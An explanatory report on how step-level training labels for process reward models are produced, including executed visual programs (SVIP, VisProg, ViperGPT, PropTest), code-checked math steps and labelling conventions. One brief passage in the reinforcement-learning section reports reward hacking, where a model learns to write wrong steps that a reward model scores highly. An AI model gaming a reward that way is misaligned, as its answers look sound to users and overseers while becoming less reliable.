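# Step-level training labels from executed programs: how they are made, what they miss, and what reward models learn from them

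## What step labels are and how a reward model uses them

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a worked solution, not only the final answer. Researchers mostly use PRMs with language models, which solve mathematics problems or answer questions about images by writing out intermediate steps. Training a PRM requires many example steps, each with a step label, usually "correct" or "incorrect". People labeled the early collections by hand, which was expensive. Several groups have since tried a cheaper method, in which a language model writes its solution as a program or a formal proof, software runs or checks it piece by piece, and the results become the labels.

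In the usual notation, a solution is a list of steps $s_1, \ldots, s_k$, and each step $s_i$ has a label $y_i$, which is 1 if the step is correct and 0 if not. A step may be a line of text, a sentence of a proof or a block of code.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes an example that shows why it is useful to label each step. The problem comes from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems. Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? One of the paper's models wrote a solution in two steps. Step 1 multiplies three outings by two changes to get 6 masks a day. Step 2 states that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplies 6 by 2 to get 12. The answer is right, so a check of the answer alone would accept the solution,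 but the step labels are $y_1 = 1$ and $y_2 = 0$. Checking the arithmetic would not catch the error either, because the multiplication in step 2 is correct and only the statement about days is wrong. Uesato and colleagues say they picked this example because it is a bad case.

Solutions often reach a correct final answer despite a wrong step, and on the hardest problems a correct answer is little guide to whether the reasoning is sound. In *ProcessBench* (2024), a benchmark for finding the first wrong step, human annotators found at least one wrong step in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions with a correct final answer. The share was 18.8% on the harder competition problems of MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

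How a model is trained also affects how often it makes a wrong step on the way to a right answer. Uesato and colleagues compared a model trained to imitate human-written solutions with one trained only on whether its final answers were right. The two got nearly the same share of answers wrong (22.3% and 23.5%), but among their right answers, 11.4% of the first model's solutions contained a wrong step, against 19.8% of the second's. These figures are noisy. The 19.8% would be 31.7% if one rater's objection were enough to count a solution as flawed, and 7.9% if two raters had to agree.

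### Outcome and process reward models

An outcome reward model scores a whole solution by whether its final answer is right. Its training labels take almost no work to produce when an answer key exists, because a program can compare the final answer with the key. The solution to the problem about Tyrion's masks gets an outcome label of 1, so its bad second step enters the training data as part of a solution labeled correct. A process reward model (PRM) takes the problem and the steps so far and scores the latest step, so its training data needs a label for each step.

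On easy problems, outcome and process reward models differ less than their definitions suggest. Uesato and colleagues trained an outcome model to predict, after every step, whether the finished solution would reach the right answer. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They guess that the model learned to recognise sound steps because this is simpler than working out the answer internally. They warn against generalising from this result, because wrong steps seldom lead to right answers in grade-school arithmetic. The ProcessBench figures suggest that this happens more often on harder problems.

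Some researchers also use "process reward model" for a model that estimates how likely a partial solution is to end in the right answer, as Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. That likelihood is different from the correctness of a step. A correct step may not help solve the problem, and a solver can still reach the right answer after noticing and fixing a mistake. Checking a step with a program gives evidence about its correctness, and this report uses the term in that sense from here on.

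### The training loss

Let $r_i$ be the PRM's score for step $i$, a number between 0 and 1 that one can read as the probability that the step is correct. Training adjusts the model to make the following quantity, the cross-entropy loss, as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \left[\, y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i) \,\right]$$

For each step, the label sets one of the two terms to zero. If the label is 1, the step contributes $-\log r_i$, which is near zero when the score is near 1 and grows without limit as the score approaches 0. If the label is 0, the step contributes $-\log(1 - r_i)$, which is near zero when the score is near 0 and grows without limit as the score approaches 1.

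Suppose a half-trained PRM gives Tyrion's two steps the scores 0.95 and 0.80. With labels 1 and 0, the loss is $-\log 0.95 - \log 0.20$, or about 1.66 (in natural logarithms). Nearly all of it comes from the bad step, which the model scores too high. If further training lowers the second score to 0.10, the loss falls to about 0.16.

*Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the FoVer method, and *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) both print the loss without its minus sign. Without the sign, the sum is the log-likelihood, which should be maximised. It comes to −1.66 for the bad scores above and −0.16 for the good ones, so minimising it would favour the bad scores. Gadetsky and colleagues write their objective with an explicit "max", and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints the loss with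 its minus sign. The error is almost certainly only in the printed formula, since a model trained to minimise that formula would have learned to score wrong steps above correct ones.

Models produce the score in different ways. Kamoi and colleagues fine-tune an ordinary language model to output the word "correct" or "incorrect" for each step. Gadetsky and colleagues insert a special marker after each step and attach a small network that converts the model's internal state at that marker into a probability. Some recent verifiers do not use this loss. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) trains a verifier that writes out its reasoning before it labels the steps. The training uses reinforcement learning, with a reward for labels that match the training data.

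### Choosing among samples

The simpler use of a trained PRM is best-of-N selection, which leaves the language model unchanged. The language model writes N solutions to the same problem, the PRM scores them all, and the user keeps the one with the highest score.

This needs one number per solution, but a PRM returns one per step. Wang et al. and Kamoi et al. both use the lowest step score, which is a common choice. Suppose solution A has step scores of 0.98, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.30, and solution B has 0.75, 0.80, 0.78 and 0.76. A has the higher average (0.81 against 0.77), but it contains a step that is probably wrong, and one wrong step can invalidate an argument. The lowest-score rule picks B (0.75 against 0.30). However, under this rule, a good solution can be rejected because the PRM wrongly gives a single step a low score.

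Wang and colleagues compared ways of selecting an answer from 256 solutions per problem, drawn from a 70-billion-parameter model on 500 MATH problems. The most frequent answer was right 39.4% of the time, the solution scored highest by an outcome reward model 40.4%, and the solution scored highest by their PRM 44.5%. On GSM8K the PRM's lead over the outcome model was much smaller, 93.2% against 91.8%. One can also combine voting with scoring by adding up the scores of all solutions that share an answer and picking the answer with the largest total. With a different model, of 67 billion parameters, this raised the MATH figure from 47.0% to 48.1% but lowered the GSM8K figure from 93.3% to 92.5%.

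Best-of-N accuracy is an indirect measure of a PRM, though researchers often report it as a measure of the PRM itself. On problems with an answer key, it is how often the chosen solution ends in the right answer, so a PRM that scores Tyrion's two-step solution highest gets full credit for it.

### Reward in reinforcement learning

The other use is to train the language model. In reinforcement learning, the model produces solutions, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce solutions like those that earned higher rewards. An outcome reward is given only once, at the end, so it doesn't show which step of a thirty-step solution was wrong. A PRM can give a reward after every step. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the reward for step $t$ to the logarithm of its score, $\log r_t$ in the notation above. A step with a score of 0.99 then receives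 a reward of about −0.01, and a step with a score of 0.10 receives about −2.3.

Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with per-step rewards using PPO, a standard algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model. Accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. PPO with an outcome reward model reached 81.8% on GSM8K and 31.3% on MATH.

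Uesato and colleagues instead used their PRM to build solutions one step at a time. They sampled 96 candidates for each step, kept the one with the highest score, and then trained the model to imitate the finished solutions. They saw no gain over an outcome reward model, with 12.9% of final answers wrong using the PRM and 12.7% using the outcome model. This is not very surprising, because their outcome model closely tracked the step labels.

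Reinforcement learning also depends more on the quality of the labels than selection does. Best-of-N picks from solutions the language model would have written anyway, whereas a model in training can learn to write bad steps that the PRM scores highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that the model "may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable". This is usually called reward hacking.

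### Two labelling conventions

So far a label has meant "this step is correct". That meaning is clear until the first mistake in a solution, but researchers label the steps after it in two different ways. For example, the problem might be to find a shop's profit per box when it buys 8 boxes of 12 pens at \$6 a box and sells every pen for \$1. The right answer is \$6. The solution below has a mistake in step 2, where the cost should be \$48.

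| Step | Text | Independent | First-error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 boxes of 12 make 96 pens. | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | The boxes cost 8 × 6 = \$42. | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | The pens sell for 96 × 1 = \$96. | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | The profit is 96 − 42 = \$54. | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | Per box that is 54 ÷ 8 = \$6.75. | 1 | 0 |

Under the independent convention, each step is labeled on its own, given what came before. Kamoi and colleagues use this convention. Their checker tests whether a step follows from the premises and earlier results it cites, even if those results are wrong. Step 3 is true. Steps 4 and 5 follow correctly from a false number, so they also pass, and the last step is labeled "correct" even though the solution's answer is wrong. An annotator could reasonably object that \$54 is not the profit and mark step 4 wrong. Gadetsky and colleagues describe this kind of problem when they say that correctness may become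 ambiguous after the first error.

The first-error convention avoids the question by marking the first wrong step and everything after it incorrect. Uesato and colleagues adopted it for their human labels, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues use it for proofs. Each label then records whether the solution is correct up to and including that step. The convention saves human annotators work because they can stop reading at the first error. However, a mistaken error label also makes the labels on later correct steps wrong. If a checker wrongly flags step 2 of a correct five-step solution, the first-error convention produces four wrong labels, while the independent convention produces one.

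The choice matters less when solutions are selected by their lowest step score than when they are selected by their average. A perfect PRM of either kind would give the pen solution a lowest score of 0, but the average would be 0.2 from a first-error PRM and 0.8 from the other kind. Per-step rewards in reinforcement learning would also differ widely, because a first-error PRM keeps penalising sound steps after the error.

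The choice matters a great deal when one group tests its model on another group's labels. PRMBench, a benchmark for PRMs, marks only the erroneous steps as wrong in its default score. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had told their models to mark every step after the first error as wrong too, and they point out that this score would have penalised every model for following that instruction. On the pen problem, a model that followed it perfectly would be scored as wrong on three of five steps. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues instead counted how often a model finds the first error, which works because the two conventions agree up to and including that step. ProcessBench avoids the problem because it records nothing beyond the first error. Gadetsky and colleagues also stop at the first error in their account of how a PRM learns from labelled data. Their objective adds up the log-probabilities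 of "correct" for each step before the first error and of "incorrect" for the error itself, and ignores the rest.

### Where the labels come from

There are four main sources of step labels.

- People read a solution and mark its steps, or mark the first one that is wrong.
- Rollout labelling has a language model continue the solution several times from a given step and labels the step by how often those continuations reach the known answer.
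- A model judge, often a stronger language model than the one that wrote the solution, reads the step and gives a verdict.
- A checker, such as an interpreter, a logic solver or a proof assistant, runs or verifies a version of the step in code or logic.

Some groups also mix these methods. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) combines rollouts with a model judge, and *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) has a separate category for methods that start from a little manual work and expand it automatically.

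Researchers looked for alternatives to human annotators because human labels are expensive. Uesato and colleagues confined their study to one dataset because finding annotators who could judge the reasoning was a large up-front expense. To save money, they bought labels only for problems that their model's majority answer got wrong. After discarding about a fifth of the data, partly because some annotators disagreed too often with the others, they had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. PRM800K, the human-labelled dataset that many later PRMs train on, has about 800,000 step labels, but its problems are still short ones with a checkable answer.

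Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that human evaluation also gets more expensive as reasoning grows longer, and that near or above expert difficulty, evaluators may need a model's help to find the errors. Rollouts don't need annotators, but they do need a known final answer, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues note that a proof has none. A checker needs neither annotators nor a known answer, but it does need the step in a form it accepts. A language model usually does this translation from ordinary language, called formalisation, and can get it wrong.

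## Labelling the steps of visual tasks by running generated programs

An interpreter or a logic solver cannot check a sentence such as "the cup is to the left of the plate" against a photograph. Visual programming partly avoids this problem. A language model answers a question about an image by writing code that calls vision modules, such as an object detector, and each piece of code produces a value that software can inspect. A model then writes the steps in ordinary language by describing what the code did, so the translation runs from code to language, the reverse of formalisation.

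Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used visual programs to produce training data for a reward model in *Benchmarking Multimodal CoT Reward Model Stepwise by Visual Program*. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, a solution written out in steps. Their method, SVIP, gives each step three labels instead of one, and only one of the three comes purely from running the code.

### Visual programs

In *Visual Programming*, Gupta and Kembhavi (2022) built VisProg around GPT-3, a text-only language model. They gave GPT-3 example instructions paired with hand-written programs, followed by a new instruction, and GPT-3 wrote a program for it without seeing the image. Each line names a module, its inputs and a variable for its output. For example, to answer whether a small truck is to the left or right of the people wearing helmets, the program locates those people, crops the image to the region on one side of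 them, checks that region for a small truck, and returns "left" or "right" depending on whether it finds one.

VisProg had 20 modules. Some were neural networks, such as a face detector, and others were ordinary routines for cropping, counting or arithmetic. An interpreter ran the program line by line and stored each output under its variable name. Gupta and Kembhavi also had the interpreter collect these values into a "visual rationale", a page with the inputs and outputs of every line, so that a user could find where an answer went wrong. SVIP later used this kind of record to label steps without a human reader.

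A few months later, *ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) replaced VisProg's small command language with ordinary Python. It gave Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, a description of the functions it could call. The function `find` returns the image regions that contain a named object. `simple_query` puts a short question about a region to a vision-language model (one that takes both images and text), and `llm_query` asks a language model for outside knowledge. For the question "How many muffins can each kid have for it to be fair?", the generated program found eight muffins and two kids, then divided 8 by 2 in Python.

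Surís and colleagues write that running programs this way "guarantees faithfulness by construction". The guarantee covers the division of eight by two that produced the answer of 4, but not the eight itself, which came from a neural detector that can miscount. ViperGPT answered only 48.1% of questions correctly on GQA, a benchmark of multi-step questions about images, compared with 44.7% for BLIP-2, the vision-language model behind its `simple_query` function. That accuracy is mediocre for a question-answering system, but the programs are a reasonable starting point for training data because a reward model needs many incorrect steps to learn from, though identifying those steps is the hard part.

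### How SVIP writes and runs its programs

Gao and colleagues generate a program one block at a time, whereas VisProg and ViperGPT produced the whole program in one pass. They give the question and the image to GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model that accepts images as well as text, and ask for a comment describing the first step, followed by the code for that step only. In each later request, they also include the blocks written so far and ask for the next one. When GPT-4o mini judges the existing code sufficient, it prints the final result and writes "Work is Done!".

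In symbols, the code writer $\pi$ produces the next block from the question $q$, the image $v$, the instructions $p$ and the code so far:

$$b_{n+1} = \pi(q, v, p, c), \qquad c = [b_1, \ldots, b_n]$$

The sequence $c$ holds code but no results, because SVIP runs the programs only after writing them. So GPT-4o mini writes the third block without the detector's output from the first.

As an illustration, take an invented photograph of a table with three mugs and two plates on it, and the question "Are there more mugs than plates on the table?" GPT-4o mini might write these three blocks:

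```python
# Step 1: Find the mugs and the plates
mugs = image_patch.find("mug")
plates = image_patch.find("plate")

# Step 2: Count them
n_mugs = len(mugs)
n_plates = len(plates)

# Step 3: Compare the counts
answer = "yes" if n_mugs > n_plates else "no"
print(answer)
```

If the detector works properly, block 1 produces two lists of image regions, one with three and one with two. Block 2 produces the numbers 3 and 2, and block 3 produces the string "yes".

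SVIP generates two candidates at every step, so the blocks form a tree. Block 1 has two versions, each version has two continuations, and so on. If every branch had three steps, the tree would contain 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 blocks and eight complete programs, one for each path from root to leaf. Real branches can differ in length. In the mug example, the other version of block 1 might pass the entire question to `simple_query` and end there. Gao and colleagues point out that harder questions produce larger trees, since more subtasks yield more blocks and so more labelled steps.

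SVIP then runs each complete program on the image, records the variables and matches every value to the block that produced it. It uses these pairs to create all three labels.

### The relevance label

A block's relevance label is positive if the block runs without an error and negative if it fails to compile or crashes. Suppose GPT-4o mini had written `image_patch.count("mug")` when `count` was not in the list of functions. Python would stop at that line, the block would produce no value, and none of the later blocks would run. Gao and colleagues call the label "relevance" because a crashed block yields only an error message, which has nothing to do with the question or the picture.

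A block counts as relevant if it runs, even if it doesn't help with the task. For example, a block that looked for spoons would be useless for comparing mugs with plates, but it would still be labelled relevant because it would run.

A crash is also weak evidence of where the mistake was. *PropTest* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) examined the errors in visual programs written by Llama3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. On GQA, the most common runtime error was misuse of the image-region object, a coding mistake. On RefCOCO, where the task is to locate a described object in an image, programs often crashed because the detector had found nothing and a later line tried to read an item from the empty list. If a mug program crashed this way in its second block, that block would get the negative label, even though the detector had failed in the first.

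Crashes are also rare compared with wrong answers. When Koo and colleagues ran ViperGPT with Llama3-8B on GQA, 3.3% of its programs crashed or contained a syntax error. Without a backup model to answer when programs failed, it got 39.1% of the questions right, so crashes and syntax errors accounted for about 5% of its failures. SVIP uses a different code writer and different questions, so its share will differ, but a large majority of the errors in visual programs probably occur in code that runs.

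### The logic label

Only the relevance label depends entirely on execution. For the logic label, SVIP uses an enhanced version of PropTest, which Koo and colleagues designed to improve visual programs rather than to label them.

PropTest follows the programming practice of writing tests before code. A language model reads the question and writes up to four assertions about what an acceptable answer should look like. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a condition is false. For the question "What kind of cuisine is this?", the tests require the answer to be a string of one or two words, and use `llm_query` to ask a language model whether it is a type of cuisine. For a question about a soccer player's sex, the answer must be "female" or "male". PropTest then shows the tests to the model that writes the program, runs the program, and applies the tests to its result. If an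 assertion fails, PropTest drops the result and asks a vision-language model the question instead.

An answer can look acceptable in all these ways and still be wrong. The mug question has two acceptable-looking answers, "yes" and "no", and a test that accepts both is no help in choosing between them. Koo and colleagues name this as the main reason why so many wrong results passed their tests. Their GQA figures give an idea of the scale. The programs that Llama3-8B wrote with PropTest got 43.8% of the questions right without the backup model, so more than half failed. Yet the tests rejected only 1,001 results, about 8% of the total. Even if every rejected result was wrong, the tests caught no more than about one in seven of the wrong answers from programs that ran to the end. (GQA scoring requires an exact match with the reference answer, so some of these "wrong" answers may have been near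 misses.)

The tests also reject some correct answers. When Koo and colleagues applied them to the reference answers, tests that used only basic Python accepted 95.7%, and tests that could also query a language model accepted 91.7%. If tests like these were used to label steps, they would produce both false passes (wrong steps labelled "correct") and false alarms (sound steps labelled "incorrect"). Judging by the figures, false passes would be much more common.

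Most of PropTest's benefit seems to come from showing the tests to the code writer, which SVIP's labelling doesn't use. When the code writer had already seen the tests, running them as well raised accuracy from 45.8% to 46.1% on GQA and from 47.3% to 48.1% on A-OKVQA, a benchmark of questions that need outside knowledge. These small gains understate how well the tests detect errors, because the backup model that replaced rejected answers was right less than half the time. Still, they are not strong evidence that running the tests is a good way to find bad code.

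Gao and colleagues apply the checks to the intermediate values of single blocks, whereas PropTest applied them only to the final result. They also add hand-written tests for basic logical operations such as AND, OR and NOT, each with known inputs and the expected output. A block that passes gets a positive logic label.

In the mug example, suppose block 3 had been `answer = n_mugs - n_plates`. The block would run and set `answer` to 1, so its relevance label would be positive. But it would fail a test that required "yes" or "no", so its logic label would be negative. Writing `>=` instead of `>` would be a subtler mistake. With three mugs and two plates, the program would still print "yes" and pass the format test. A test with two mugs and two plates would expose the mistake, but a person or a model would have to think to write it.

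It is unclear how well the generated tests fit individual blocks. The prompt that Gao and colleagues print for this label is close to the original PropTest prompt. They ask a model to test a function, `solve_query`, that carries out a query on an image, and one guideline is that "the return values do not contain numbers". That suits a program whose final answer is a word or two, but the whole output of block 2 is a pair of numbers. They also say the logic check is for blocks "with logical symbols", but every step in the dataset has a logic label, so blocks without any logic probably pass by default.

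### The attribute label

A block can run without error, pass its tests and still be wrong because a module misread the picture. SVIP's attribute label covers these cases. Gao and colleagues give the example of a module that reports "dog" for a Labrador, though this is perhaps more vague than wrong. They separate these errors from logic errors because the program's plan was sound and the fault lay in a tool it called.

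The cross-check comes from an earlier project by some of the same researchers. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *De-fine*, used comments from several models to repair visual programs. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI language model, wrote a draft program, and De-fine ran it and gathered three kinds of feedback:

- Visual feedback came from mPLUG-Owl, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. It wrote captions for the image and for the regions that the program had found, and judged whether each region matched the step that produced it. If a step was supposed to crop a face, for instance, mPLUG-Owl checked whether the crop contained a face.
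- Textual feedback came from LLaMA, a text-only model of the same size, which summarised the program's output and judged whether the steps led sensibly to the answer.
- Compile feedback consisted of error messages and warnings about the code.

GPT-3.5-Turbo then rewrote the program with this feedback in view, and the cycle could repeat.

One De-fine example asks a harder question about the muffins: if another kid arrives, how many of the muffins on the table can each kid have? The draft program counted all eight muffins in the picture, added one to the muffins instead of to the kids, and divided by two, which gives 4 after rounding down. mPLUG-Owl's captions described six muffins on the table and two in a kid's hand. According to the textual feedback, the question adds a child to the two in the picture, so the correct answer is six muffins divided among three kids, or 2 each.

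The visual feedback helped the most. De-fine's accuracy on GQA was 52.6% without feedback, 52.9% with compile feedback alone, 54.5% with visual feedback alone and 55.3% with all three kinds of feedback. These percentages measure how often the programs gave the right answer, not how often mPLUG-Owl was right when it accepted or rejected a region. A caption can improve a program by supplying a missing fact, such as the muffins in the kid's hand, even if the model that wrote it is a poor judge of whether a step is correct. SVIP needs that judgment because it aims to label the block, not repair it.

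To get a label, Gao and colleagues add a final request to a model in the role of "program evaluator". The model receives the question, the code, the intermediate values and all the feedback, and decides whether the code's output is correct. The attribute label is therefore a model's judgment, though the model has more information than a reader of the solution alone would, since it is given the exact value that each block produced and another model's description of each region.

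In one published SVIP example, the task is to name the landmark in a photograph of Munkholmen, an islet in Norway's Trondheim Fjord. The generated step includes the words "I don't know what island it is". Its relevance and logic labels are positive, since the code ran and the plan was reasonable, but its attribute label is negative. Gao and colleagues explain that a strong vision model such as GPT-4V would recognise the islet, while a weaker one such as BLIP-2 would not, and that SVIP detects the weaker model's failure.

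That explanation also implies that the cross-check can miss the module's error if the checking models also lack information about Norwegian islets, or make the same mistake about a picture. In another published example, all three labels were positive for a step that gave the wrong side length for a triangle.

### A missed mug

Now suppose one of the three mugs is half hidden behind a jug and the detector misses it. The code is the same, but `find("mug")` returns two regions instead of three. The program compares two with two and prints "no", which is wrong. Under Gao and colleagues' definitions, the labels for this run should be as follows.

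| Block | Value with all mugs found | Value with one mug missed | Relevance | Logic | Attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find | 3 mug regions, 2 plate regions | 2 mug regions, 2 plate regions | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2. Count | 3 and 2 | 2 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Compare | "yes" | "no" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nothing crashed, so the relevance labels are all positive. The logic labels are positive too, because "no" is an allowed answer and two is not greater than two. Only the attribute label can show the error, and it should do so at block 1, where the program called the detector.

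It might not catch the error in practice. To verify a step, Gao and colleagues send the vision-language model the regions that the block returned and ask, "Is it possible that these pictures are the output of [substeps]?" Both mug regions contain a mug, so the correct answer is yes. The missed mug has no region, so there is no picture of it to send. If the detector had instead mistaken a bowl for a mug, the model could reject the region containing the bowl.

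The captions could still reveal the missed mug. When Gao and colleagues request a caption for a region, they also supply the whole image and ask how the object relates to it. A caption might then mention a third mug, and the evaluator might notice that the list contains only two. This is much less direct than rejecting a picture of a bowl, so the attribute label is probably better at catching false detections than missed objects, though the published results are not broken down in a way that would confirm this.

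It is less clear how to label blocks 2 and 3, which come after the first error. Neither calls a module, and both handle the faulty list correctly, so under the definition all their labels should be positive. This is the independent convention, and as in the pen problem, it gives the last step positive labels even though the answer is wrong. The evaluator may not follow the definition, however. It is asked whether "the output of the current code is correct", and a model that could see three mugs might reasonably judge "no" to be incorrect.

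Crashes work more like the first-error convention, because the blocks after a crash cannot run, and a block that does not run cannot earn a positive relevance label. A reward model trained on SVIP data may therefore be trained on some errors that count against every later step and others that count against only one step.

### Turning blocks into sentences

Most solutions that a reward model has to score are in ordinary language, so SVIP converts each block into a sentence or two. GPT-4o mini does this as well. It receives the question, the image, the block and the block's values, and writes a short explanation that begins "In this step, we use...". It has to describe the values without mentioning variable names. Image regions appear as bounding boxes, which are the coordinates of rectangles in the picture. For the run with the missed mug, the result might look like this (leaving out the coordinates):

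1. In this step, we use an object detector to find the mugs and plates on the table. It finds two mugs and two plates.
2. In this step, we use the detected objects to count each kind. There are two mugs and two plates.
3. In this step, we use the counts to compare the two kinds. Two is not greater than two, so there are not more mugs than plates.

Each sentence gets the three labels of its block. If the cross-check worked, step 1's attribute label would be negative and all other labels would be positive.

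This only works if a sentence is right or wrong in the same respects as the code behind it. Gao and colleagues state that the written steps "faithfully represent the execution trajectory of the code", so that an error in a block of code will also appear in its sentence. They support this by citing earlier work that turned program runs into written reasoning.

The mug example shows that a sentence can be faithful to the code and still need a different label. Block 2 correctly measured only the lengths of two lists, but "There are two mugs and two plates" in Step 2 is a false claim about the table. GPT-4o mini could have written "the detector's list contains two mugs", which would have been true, but people and models seldom write solutions that way.

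GPT-4o mini may also depart from the code. Since its input includes the photograph, it might correctly write "three mugs" in step 1, even though the list it was given omits the third mug. The sentence would still carry its block's negative attribute label, which would be a false alarm. It could also misdescribe a correct block and so create a false pass. SVIP assigns the labels from the code and its values, and has no later stage that compares the finished sentence with either of them.

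Blocks that crashed leave no values to describe, so a sentence about such a block can report little beyond the failure. The step about the Norwegian islet also contains an admission of not knowing the answer, even though its block ran. A reward model could learn to recognise such admissions by their wording, without using the image. That would help it on other SVIP steps, but probably not on solutions by ordinary vision-language models, where mistakes tend to be worded as confidently as everything else.

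### The dataset

Gao and colleagues took their questions from SEED-Bench-2, a collection of questions about single images, sets of images and videos. The training set, SVIP-Train, has 20,000 steps from 7,948 chains, where a chain is one program rewritten as sentences. The test set, SVIP-Test, has 5,509 steps from 1,934 chains and shares no steps with the training set. Together they cover 24 kinds of task. Professionals curated the test set, but the training set needed no manual annotation. The researchers report 83% agreement between SVIP's labels and manual ones.

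The SVIP training set has three labels per step and 60,000 labels in total, far fewer than the human-labelled PRM800K. As a comparison, Gao and colleagues combined the three labels into the usual single label with a logical AND, so that a step counts as correct only if it passes on all three. In the example of the missed mug, this would give the steps labels of 0, 1 and 1.

The chains are short, averaging about 2.5 steps in the training set and 2.8 in the test set, so the three-block mug program is slightly longer than average. One reason is that a single module call can do a lot of work, which the program cannot split into smaller steps for checking. The program that passes the whole mug question to `simple_query` has just one step, in which a neural network does all the looking, counting and comparing. The step can be labelled wrong if its answer looks wrong, but the label cannot show whether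 the network missed a mug, miscounted or confused "more" with "fewer".

### Rating visual steps without a program

Chen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards*, labelled visual reasoning without code. They gave GPT-4o the image, the question, the reference answer and a solution in ordinary language, and had it rate every step as Good, Neutral or Bad. A Neutral step is relevant but has minor flaws or gaps, or is too abstract to help. Good steps always count as correct, and Neutral steps count as correct only if the solution ended in the right answer. Chen and colleagues labelled 100,000 examples this way and another 100,000 by rollouts, with 16 continuations from each step. They acknowledge that neither method guarantees correct labels.

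This approach can label any written solution, whereas SVIP can only label steps that began as code. It also avoids the conversion problem, because GPT-4o judges the same sentence that the reward model will later see. If that sentence were "There are two mugs and two plates", GPT-4o would have to find the third mug in the photograph without a list of detected regions to compare against. The reference answer, "yes", would give it a hint that a mug is missing, but SVIP's evaluator does not receive the reference answer.

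## Checking mathematical steps with executed code

A program can check many steps of a math solution more directly than it can check a claim about a photograph, because those steps already contain a calculation. If a step gives 252 as the number of seats in 14 rows of 18, Python can multiply 14 by 18 and compare the result with 252. Other steps are harder to check because they set up the problem or draw a conclusion, which leaves Python nothing to calculate.

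### Recomputing a step

To label a step this way, the checker needs an expression and a claimed result, which a language model usually extracts from the step's text. The checker fills in values from the problem and earlier steps, computes the expression and compares the result with the claimed one. The label is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

The right comparison depends on what is being compared. An exact comparison works for whole numbers and fractions, but it can flag correct decimals as wrong. A solution may reasonably round 2/3 to 0.67, and Python's ordinary floating-point arithmetic gives 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004. A tolerance of 0.01 would accept both, but would also accept a probability of 0.005 when the correct value is 0.001. For algebra, software such as SymPy can subtract one side of an equation from the other and simplify. If a step claims that $(x+3)^2 = x^2 + 9$,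 the difference simplifies to $6x$ instead of 0, so the step is wrong.

In an invented word problem, a cinema has 14 rows of 18 seats. It sells all but 37 of them at \$9 each and pays 40% of the takings to the film's distributor. How much does it keep? The answer is \$1,161. The solution below contains a subtraction error in step 2.

| Step | Text | Check with claimed values | Label | Check with recomputed values | Label |
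|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 rows of 18 make 252 seats. | 14 × 18 = 252 | 1 | 14 × 18 = 252 | 1 |
| 2 | Without the 37 empty ones, that is 225 sold seats. | 252 − 37 = 215 | 0 | 252 − 37 = 215 | 0 |
| 3 | The tickets bring in \$2,025. | 225 × 9 = 2,025 | 1 | 215 × 9 = 1,935 | 0 |
| 4 | The cinema keeps 60% of that, or \$1,215. | 2,025 × 0.6 = 1,215 | 1 | 1,935 × 0.6 = 1,161 | 0 |

The labels for steps 3 and 4 depend on which number the checker carries forward from step 2. If it carries the solution's 225, only the slip fails, as under the independent convention. If it carries the recomputed 215, every step that depends on the slip fails too. This is close to the first-error convention, except that a later step that doesn't use the wrong number still passes.

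The checker also depends on extracting the right expression. Step 4 doesn't contain 2,025 × 0.6, so a language model has to infer it from "keeps 60% of that". If the solution had mistakenly multiplied by 0.4, the code would still have confirmed the multiplication, as it would in the solution about Tyrion's masks.

### Code for calculations, a judge for the rest

*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) separates the parts of a solution that code can check from those it can't. It uses the results to find and repair mistakes rather than to train a reward model, but the same division would apply to labelling.

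They start by having a language model read the problem alone and list its facts, assumptions and constraints. A model that had already read the solution might leave out a constraint that the solution breaks. In a second request, the model sees the solution and translates it into steps of four types:

- A COMPUTE step assigns a value to a variable, for example `x = 2 * 15`. A program evaluates the expression and compares the result with the value that the solution claims.
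- An ASSUME step takes a premise from the problem. A model judge decides whether the premise is consistent with the list from the first request.
- A DEDUCE step draws an inference from stated premises by a named rule, such as transitivity. A model judge decides whether the inference follows. Inferences that fit none of the named rules go under a general one called "direct deduction".
- A CONCLUDE step gives the final answer, and a model judge decides whether it follows from the earlier claims.

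In the cinema problem, subtracting 37 from 252 would be a COMPUTE step, so running the code would reveal the error. The claim that the distributor gets 40% would be an ASSUME step, so the judge would have to detect any confusion between the distributor's share and the cinema's.

Code also runs checks outside the COMPUTE steps. It confirms that each step cites only earlier claims, and it tests any constraint that the model wrote as an expression. In a planning task, for instance, it can test whether a robot ever enters a forbidden square.

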